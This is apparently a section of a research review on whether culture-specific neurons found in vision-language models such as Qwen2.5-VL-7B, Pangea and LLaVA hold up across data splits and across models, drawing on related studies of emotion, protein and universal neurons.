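The closest direct evidence comes from Zhao, Schuller and Sisman's study of emotion recognition, which applied the same scores to audio models. For each of three speech datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast), they ranked neurons on some of the recordings and tested the masks on others. On average, switching off the neurons that CAS selected for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13.5 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 11.7 in Kimi-Audio and 14.6 in Audio Flamingo 3.

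These are the self–cross gaps for CAS in each collection, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −14.9 | −23.0 | −7.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.1 | −10.8 | −12.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.1 | −16.8 | −15.1 |

The gap is large in all nine cases, which is much better evidence of a repeatable effect than a single split can provide. But its size varies between datasets. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the gap is almost three times as large on MELD as on MSP-Podcast, even when measured with the same score. A self–cross gap measured on CVQA could likewise differ a lot from one measured with other questions about the same cultures.

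Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also varied how many correctly answered recordings per emotion they used to rank the neurons. Rankings from a small number of recordings had about the same effect on accuracy as rankings from hundreds. From this they conclude that the rankings themselves become largely stable, but they measured only accuracy, and two lists with little overlap can lower accuracy by the same amount. They also ran this test only for CAS, in one model and one collection.

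Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues ran a similar test on emotional speech generation. The effects were noisy with 10 successful examples per emotion and became clearer with 20 and 50. Using 100 mainly reduced the side effects on other emotions. By that standard, the 39 to 111 correct answers for most culture groups might be enough.

Ranking neurons is harder for cultures than for emotions in at least one respect. The emotion-recognition study uses five emotions per collection and selects 0.5% of neurons for each. If each emotion leads on a fifth of the neurons, CAS selects the largest 2.5% of those leads, compared with the largest 25% for cultures. Many neurons near the cultural cut-off probably have small leads that another sample of photographs could reverse. The emotion study also used equal numbers of correct answers for each emotion, so no emotion had the disadvantage that Japan has in CVQA.

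Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues did compare lists directly. They used CAS to rank neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B twice, once on generated speech that an automatic judge had accepted as having the right emotion and once on speech that human listeners had accepted:

| Emotion | Jaccard overlap | Shared neurons, as a share of each list |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.217 | 35.7% |
| Happy | 0.075 | 14.0% |
| Sad | 0.109 | 19.6% |
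| Surprise | 0.071 | 13.3% |

The average overlap is 0.118. Random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.0025, so the agreement is far above chance, but about four out of five neurons differ. Amplifying the neurons from either list made the requested emotion more common, by 4.3 percentage points for the automatic judge's list and 3.2 for the human listeners' list. The two rankings differ in who judged the speech as well as in which examples they used, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing new examples.

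The lists were also spread across the decoder's layers in nearly the same way. So two lists don't necessarily contain the same neurons just because their charts of neurons per layer look similar, and the similar charts that the culture study reports for its scores and models are weak evidence that they do.

The results are less consistent when the source of the recordings changes. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman ranked neurons on one collection and switched them off while testing the model on another. Switching off the neurons for an emotion often still affected that emotion most, but the strength of the effect depended on the pair of collections and sometimes on which of the two was used for ranking. Neurons for neutral speech transferred worst. The researchers suggest that these variations come from differences in speaking style, recording conditions and annotation.

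In speech generation, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues tested emotion neurons on speakers they hadn't used for ranking. The effect remained strong for anger, shrank for surprise and sadness, and was close to zero or slightly negative for happiness. A speaker's voice may affect an emotion ranking much as a contributor's photographs affect a culture ranking. With at most three contributors for each country–language pair, a list of neurons for Norway could partly reflect how one person takes pictures. No one has tested the culture neurons on a second benchmark, such as CulturalVQA.

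### How much lists change in other studies

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) measured list stability with more data than the culture study had for most of its groups. They studied two protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids much as text models predict missing words. They looked for the neurons and attention heads that help the models fill in a gap in a segment that appears twice in a protein, with small differences between the copies.

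They ran the search five times with different random seeds. The seeds changed the data, not the models. Each run drew a new sample of 1,000 proteins, used half of them to rank components by their estimated effect on the prediction, and used the other half for testing. Pomerants and colleagues then kept only the components that appeared in at least four of the five runs:

| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
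| Neurons selected in at least one run | 9,461 | 19,233 |
| Neurons selected in at least four runs | 3,394 (36%) | 3,510 (18%) |
| Attention heads selected in at least one run | 180 | 124 |
| Attention heads selected in at least four runs | 149 (83%) | 102 (82%) |

If each run had picked neurons at random, fewer than 20 in either model would have appeared in four or more lists. So each model has a substantial stable core, but most of the neurons that appeared in any list were outside it. The lists still worked about equally well because the researchers made each one just large enough to preserve about 80% of the model's performance on the task.

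Pomerants and colleagues think neurons are less consistent than attention heads partly because a fixed percentage was selected in every layer, and partly because some neurons matter only for particular examples. Both explanations could apply to cultures, because Zhao and colleagues also use a fixed percentage, and a neuron that responds to one kind of building may matter for only a few photographs. The culture rankings also use fewer examples, with at most 111 correct answers for any unpooled group in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 500 proteins per run. But firing probabilities may be steadier than estimated effects, so the protein results can't predict the overlap for cultures.

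More data generally helps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which matches neurons between language models, found that the set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew from a thousand to 100 million tokens. But adding more photographs by the same three people would only make the measurement of their photographs more precise, not more representative of the country.

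A list of neurons can also change when the data comes from a different source, even if the target stays the same. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares lists of neurons for detecting text from different AI models. The average overlap between two lists was 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance. This average hides a difference between pairs of models. The overlap ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 when both models were trained to follow instructions, but never exceeded 0.05 when only one had that training.

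Rewording the questions may also change the rankings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes rewording from drawing new examples of the same kind. Its search method made circuits much more stable across new samples, but different prompt templates still tended to activate different circuits.

Zhao and colleagues use one question template throughout. Rewording it would probably change their rankings very little, because most of the tokens they count are image tokens that precede the text. Rewording could have a larger effect on how much the masks hurt performance, since the model has to use what it recognized to answer a differently worded question.

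Error bars can also change which conclusions hold. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tests neurons for Chinese and English in 17 language models, using 44 sentences per language. It calculates 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. When the English neurons were switched off, the difference between the two languages was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17.

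Combining the two languages into a single measure, much like the self–cross gap, gave a significantly positive result in every model. An average can therefore be clearly positive even when the evidence for one of the categories is weak. In the culture study, the average gap for CAS in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is equally clear, but we can't tell from it which of the 25 cultures have neurons of their own.

### How to test the culture rankings

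A sound test would repeat the search on many splits and compare it with searches in which the culture labels mean nothing. Most of the work could use a single recording:

1. Record every neuron's firing count separately for each question, instead of adding the counts up for each culture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this means about 5.5 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers could then calculate rankings for any split without running the model again.
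2. Split the photographs at random and keep all questions about a photograph in the same half. Use each half once for ranking and once for testing, and repeat this for at least ten splits. Where contributors can be identified, also try splits that keep each contributor's photographs together.
3. Use the same number of photographs for every culture, with the same mix of subjects. This stops small groups from gaining more chance leads and food neurons from counting as culture neurons. It also limits every group to the size of the smallest, so researchers may have to combine some of CVQA's ten subject categories.
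4. Shuffle the culture labels between photographs, so that each of the 25 groups contains a random mixture of countries, and repeat the ranking and the ablations.

The shuffled groups would provide a better baseline than the overlap between random lists. If CAS mostly selects neurons from a few layers, two of its lists will share more than 1% of their neurons even if the neurons have nothing to do with culture. Shuffling the labels accounts for this overlap. LAP's lists should overlap just as much with shuffled labels as with real ones, which would show that their overlap doesn't depend on culture.

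Researchers could also use shuffled labels to test the effect of repeated photographs. They would shuffle the labels by photograph but split the data by question, so that some photographs appear in both halves. The groups would no longer correspond to cultures, so any self–cross gap beyond chance would have to come from the repeated photographs. If that gap were close to the 4.88 points that CAS achieves in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original result would be weak evidence for culture-specific neurons.

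Researchers could report the correlation between the two halves' scores and correct it for the smaller amount of data in each half. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, does this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is that correlation. If *r* is 0.5, the estimated reliability of a ranking based on all the data is about 0.67.

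The share of splits in which each neuron appears would be more informative than the average overlap between lists. An overlap of about 0.1 could mean that 1,000 neurons are on every list and the other 4,300 places change at random. It could also mean that the lists draw on a much larger group of neurons, none of which appears especially often. In the first case, researchers could switch off only the 1,000 recurring neurons and check whether performance on the target culture still drops. In the second, that performance would depend on many interchangeable neurons, and no single list of 5,304 would identify the culture's neurons.

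The ablations would take the most compute, because testing 25 masks on half of CVQA requires about 130,000 answers for each score and split. Researchers could compare lists across all the splits and run the ablations on only a few of them.

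## Do the findings hold when the model changes?

A neuron list that stayed the same on every split of CVQA would still describe only one model. Zhao and colleagues searched three models, but the resulting lists can't be compared neuron by neuron because separately trained models have no common numbering for their neurons.

### Why the lists can't be compared directly

A feed-forward block adds up one contribution per neuron. With *g*, *v* and *W* as before, and *j* numbering the neurons in a layer,

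output = Σ *g*(*j*) × *v*(*j*) × (row *j* of *W*)

Swapping neurons 5 and 900 in a layer, by exchanging their weights in all three tables, would leave the model's answers exactly the same, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Training usually starts from random weights, so chance decides which position ends up with which function. Neuron 900 in layer 7 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore has no special connection to neuron 900 in layer 7 of LLaVA.

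Neuron numbering carries over when developers continue training an existing model. Pangea's decoder was trained from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so researchers could check whether Pangea's India neurons also respond to text about India in the original language model. It is less clear whether the numbering matches between Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their decoders have the same number of layers and neurons, but the numbering would match only if the Qwen2.5 language model was trained from Qwen2's weights. Correlating the weights at matching positions would show whether it was.

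Other comparisons work for any pair of models. Researchers can compare which score works best (CAS beats MAD in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea, but not in LLaVA) and which layers the neurons are in. They can also look for pairs of neurons that respond to the same inputs.

### Three models, two language-model families

Pangea processes images much as LLaVA does, but its decoder comes from the Qwen family. Its results are closer to Qwen's than to LLaVA's. For CAS, the self–cross gap in accuracy is −3.61 points in Pangea, −4.88 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and −0.76 in LLaVA. This suggests that the language model matters more than how the image is cut into tokens. The training data could also explain the difference between Pangea and LLaVA, because LLaVA's developers paired images only with English text, while Pangea's used 39 languages.

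The study has a clear success in one language-model family and a weak result in another. Two related decoders gave similar results, which is useful evidence that the finding holds under different image training but little evidence that it holds in unrelated models.

The evidence from text models is broader. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* covers six models from five families. Switching off the culture-general neurons lowered accuracy on BLEnD by 21 to 30 points in all six. The culture-specific results were less consistent. The neurons for China and South Korea mattered most for their own country in every model, but those for Iran often didn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the Indonesia neurons lowered the scores of all 16 cultures.

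The number of neurons per country is less consistent across models. The counts can differ between countries because the method's filters remove different numbers of candidates for each one. Of the eight countries tested, South Korea has the most neurons in four models, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models have more neurons dedicated to Korean culture. But in Gemma-3-12B it has the fewest, with 2,101, compared with 3,041 for the United States. A claim that one culture has more neurons than another therefore needs testing in several models.

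### Where the neurons are

Layers are numbered from 0, the first one after the input. These are the main concentrations that the studies report:

| Models and method | Material | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all scores together | Photographs, English questions | Layer 0 and layers 6–8 of 28 |
| Pangea-7B, all scores together | Photographs, English questions | Much the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
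| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, MAD | Photographs, English questions | Layers 15–24 of 32 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, CAS | Photographs, English questions | Relatively more in layers 0–6 |
| Six text models, CULNIG | English questions | Early to middle layers |
| Four text models, CAPE | Text in six languages | Upper layers |

Zhao and colleagues write in the introduction that the neurons concentrate in mid-to-late layers, but in the results that they cluster in early to middle ones. The second description fits Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because layers 6–8 are in the first third of the decoder. The first fits the neurons MAD selects in LLaVA. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CAS also selects neurons more evenly across the later layers than MAD, which mostly skips layers 15–18.

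The strength of the clusters is hard to judge. If the 5,304 neurons in a Qwen2.5-VL-7B mask were spread evenly, each layer would have about 189, but the study shows the actual counts only as colors on a logarithmic scale, which makes large differences between layers look smaller.

The cluster in layer 0 probably consists of neurons that respond to simple cues. In that layer, each image token has been through only one round of attention in the decoder, so its vector still contains mostly information from the vision encoder. A layer-0 neuron could respond to a texture, a color or a fragment of an Indian festival name, but the decoder has done little processing that could connect tilgul with Makar Sankrant.

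The CULNIG results allow only a limited comparison with those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the plots for all six models show culture-general neurons. For neurons specific to one culture, the researchers plot only China's, in Gemma-3-12B. The top neurons for two other cultures in that model do seem to agree with the Qwen2.5-VL-7B results. The top Iran-specific neuron is in layer 8 of 48, and the top South Korea-specific neuron is in layer 13.

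They also tested whether the neurons' location matters without switching any neurons off. They trained Gemma-3-12B further on one of two English language tasks, changing only about 10% of its parameters. In one version they changed the parts with the most culture-general neurons, which were all feed-forward blocks in early to middle layers. In the other they changed parts with no such neurons, mainly very early attention and very late layers. Both versions improved at the task, but only the first got worse on the cultural benchmarks. This is good evidence that those blocks matter for cultural knowledge, but it doesn't show that they are specific to it, because the test had no benchmark for other kinds of factual knowledge.

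CAPE's neurons are in the upper layers in all four text models, although Llama-2-7B has a second peak near the bottom. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, is the language model on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B is based, so Namazifard and Galke found upper-layer neurons in nearly the same decoder where Zhao and colleagues found early-layer ones. Further training on images may have changed the decoder, and the CAPE search probably covered less than a fifth of its neurons. But the difference is more likely due to the test material, because the CAPE study used text in each culture's own language. In the vision-language study, all the questions were in English and most tokens came from photographs, so there was no reason for neurons that produce Persian or Danish to stand out.

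The layers where culture neurons appear therefore depend on the questions and the score as well as on the model. Two models can have culture neurons in the same layers and still process culture differently. Finding the neurons in different layers is also weak evidence that the models process culture differently.

### Why is LLaVA different?

Zhao and colleagues have suggested that LLaVA stores cultural information more diffusely, although in the published version they mention only its "resistance to specific targeting". If the information is spread over many neurons that each contribute a little, masking any 1% of neurons will remove little of it. Alternatively, LLaVA may have a small set of culture neurons that MAD and CAS fail to find.

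Some simpler explanations don't work. LLaVA gets an average of 47% of the evaluation questions right, close to Pangea's 49%, so its low accuracy can't be the reason. Its neurons' firing probabilities vary more across cultures, on average, than those of the other two models, which rules out the explanation that they fire equally for all cultures. LAPE's masks lower LLaVA's accuracy by more than 4 points, so losing 1% of its neurons can affect it.

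Masks from CAS change only slightly more of LLaVA's answers about the target culture than a random mask does, whereas in Qwen2.5-VL-7B they change almost three times as many. So LLaVA has neurons that are selective for a culture, but its answers depend only slightly on the ones CAS selects.

This fits both explanations. Diffuse storage is supported by the fact that MAD and CAS select neurons from largely different layers of LLaVA but get equally weak results. If one part of the decoder held most of the cultural information, one of the two scores would probably have given stronger results.

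The MAD and CAS scores could miss the neurons that LLaVA needs, because they measure only how neurons fire, not how much the neurons contribute to the answer. But this limitation alone doesn't explain why LLaVA differs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since it applies to both models and CAS still finds neurons in Qwen that matter for particular cultures.

I lean slightly toward diffuse storage, but two experiments could change that. The first would rank LLaVA's neurons by how much their effect on the answer differs across cultures. If a 1% mask chosen this way produced a large self–cross gap, the original scores had missed the relevant neurons. The second would enlarge the CAS masks in steps from 1% to 5%. If storage is diffuse, accuracy on the target culture should keep falling faster than accuracy on the others.

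Repeating the search on a LLaVA-v1.6 model with a different decoder would also help. The version that Huo and colleagues used to study visual domains has about 352,000 decoder neurons and the Mistral version has about 459,000, so their language models differ. If the gap were large in one version and small in the other, the language model would be the likely cause.

### Matching neurons by what they respond to

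A neuron in one model can have a counterpart in another even if their indices don't correspond. To find such pairs, researchers can run the same inputs through both models, record every neuron's activation at every token, and look for neurons across the two models whose activations rise and fall together.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They used 100 million tokens of text and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good by chance. They therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of a layer's neurons, and calculated

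excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. Only about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The best matches tended to be at similar depths in the two models.

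These models had the same design and training data, so models as different as Qwen and LLaVA would probably have fewer matching neurons. Some of the universal neurons had clear functions, including one that responded to medical texts, the kind of broad subject a culture neuron might respond to.

Universal neurons also tend to fire less often than others. Their activations are usually negative and occasionally strongly positive. The culture scores measure differences in percentage points, which gives higher scores to neurons that fire often. They may therefore be most likely to miss the neurons that are most likely to recur in another model.

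*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a June 2026 study, extends the matching to models with up to 30 billion parameters. It defines Rosetta neurons as pairs in which each neuron is the other's most correlated match. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. For images, they resampled the activations onto a common grid.

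Between two fully trained Pythia models of the same size, differing in random seed, they found these matches:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.68. If that trend held up to the 530,432 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's decoder, about 16,000 (3%) would have a match in a second training run, and a random 1% mask would contain about 160 of these. This baseline is a long extrapolation from small text models. If India's mask contained many more matched neurons than a random mask of the same size, that would suggest its neurons did not arise by chance in one training run.

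Some neurons can be matched across model families. The researchers found 2,672 mutual best matches between Pythia-160M and the GPT-2 model of similar size, not far below the 3,156 between two Pythia seeds. But the count depends heavily on the definition of a match. Only 1.3% of Pythia-160M's neurons are universal by Gurnee and colleagues' excess-correlation threshold. Mutual best matches are more common partly because they don't require a minimum correlation.

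The set of matches also depends on the amount of data. It became steadily more stable as the researchers increased the text from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, and they chose 10 million to balance stability against computation. They also varied the number of images from 1 to 50,000, and successive sets were almost identical by the end of that range. CVQA has only 5,239 images, but matching doesn't require culture labels, so researchers could match neurons using any large image collection and use CVQA only to rank them.

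Another result suggests that matching could help check whether a neuron is as specific as its strongest examples imply. The researchers picked two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B that both activated most strongly on JavaScript code. Only one had a match in another model. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of functions in six programming languages. The matched neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. The unmatched one scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a neuron's strongest examples can mislead. A neuron whose top images are all Indian sweets might likewise respond to many other things.

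Nobody seems to have matched culture neurons in this way. The June 2026 study matched text models with text models and vision models with vision models, and didn't include the decoder of a vision-language model. The comparison needs activations for individual tokens, or at least individual photographs. The 25 firing probabilities that Zhao and colleagues recorded for each neuron are too few, because with about 459,000 candidates in LLaVA, the best match for a Qwen neuron would often have a correlation above 0.7 by chance.

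If researchers did find matching neurons in two models, they could switch off the matched and unmatched parts of a culture's mask separately. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) makes a similar comparison in language models by zeroing universal neurons and a control group. For cultures, the comparison would show whether the neurons two models share are also the ones that matter for their answers.

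### Newer and larger models

No published study seems to have tested for culture neurons in vision-language models newer or larger than these three. Wang and colleagues cite the culture study but look for neurons tied to tasks rather than cultures.

The Rosetta study gives some reason to expect clearer results in larger models. As models grow, the matched neurons become more selective, and more of their strongest activations fall on specialized material such as code and mathematics. The researchers explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. A feature is anything useful to represent, and the feature ranked *r* has an importance proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1. The network divides a budget proportional to its number of neurons, *N*, so as to maximize

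Σ importance(*r*) × ln(1 + *s*(*r*))

where *s*(*r*) measures how cleanly a single neuron represents the feature. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings little benefit. In the best solution, the most important features get neurons largely to themselves, and the rest share. The number of features with their own neuron grows as *N*^(1/β). With the measured exponent of 0.68, doubling the number of neurons would increase it by about 60%.

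If this theory is right, knowledge about a culture that is rare in the training data would be spread over shared neurons in a small model and might have its own neurons in a larger one. The theory would also make it more plausible that LLaVA spreads such knowledge across many neurons, since a model trained on English text benefits less from storing it separately. But the theory is about features in general, and nobody has tested it on cultures.

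Better models would also make the recording more reliable, because fewer of their correct answers would be lucky guesses. At 85% accuracy, only about 5 of every 85 correct answers would be lucky guesses.

Other changes would make comparison harder. Qwen3-VL feeds image information into several decoder layers, so a neuron's layer no longer shows as clearly how much the image has been processed. Its largest versions also use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward block into many smaller blocks and sends each token through only a few. A neuron's firing probability would then depend on both how often tokens reach its block and how often it fires when they do. Researchers would have to measure these separately before comparing such a model with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
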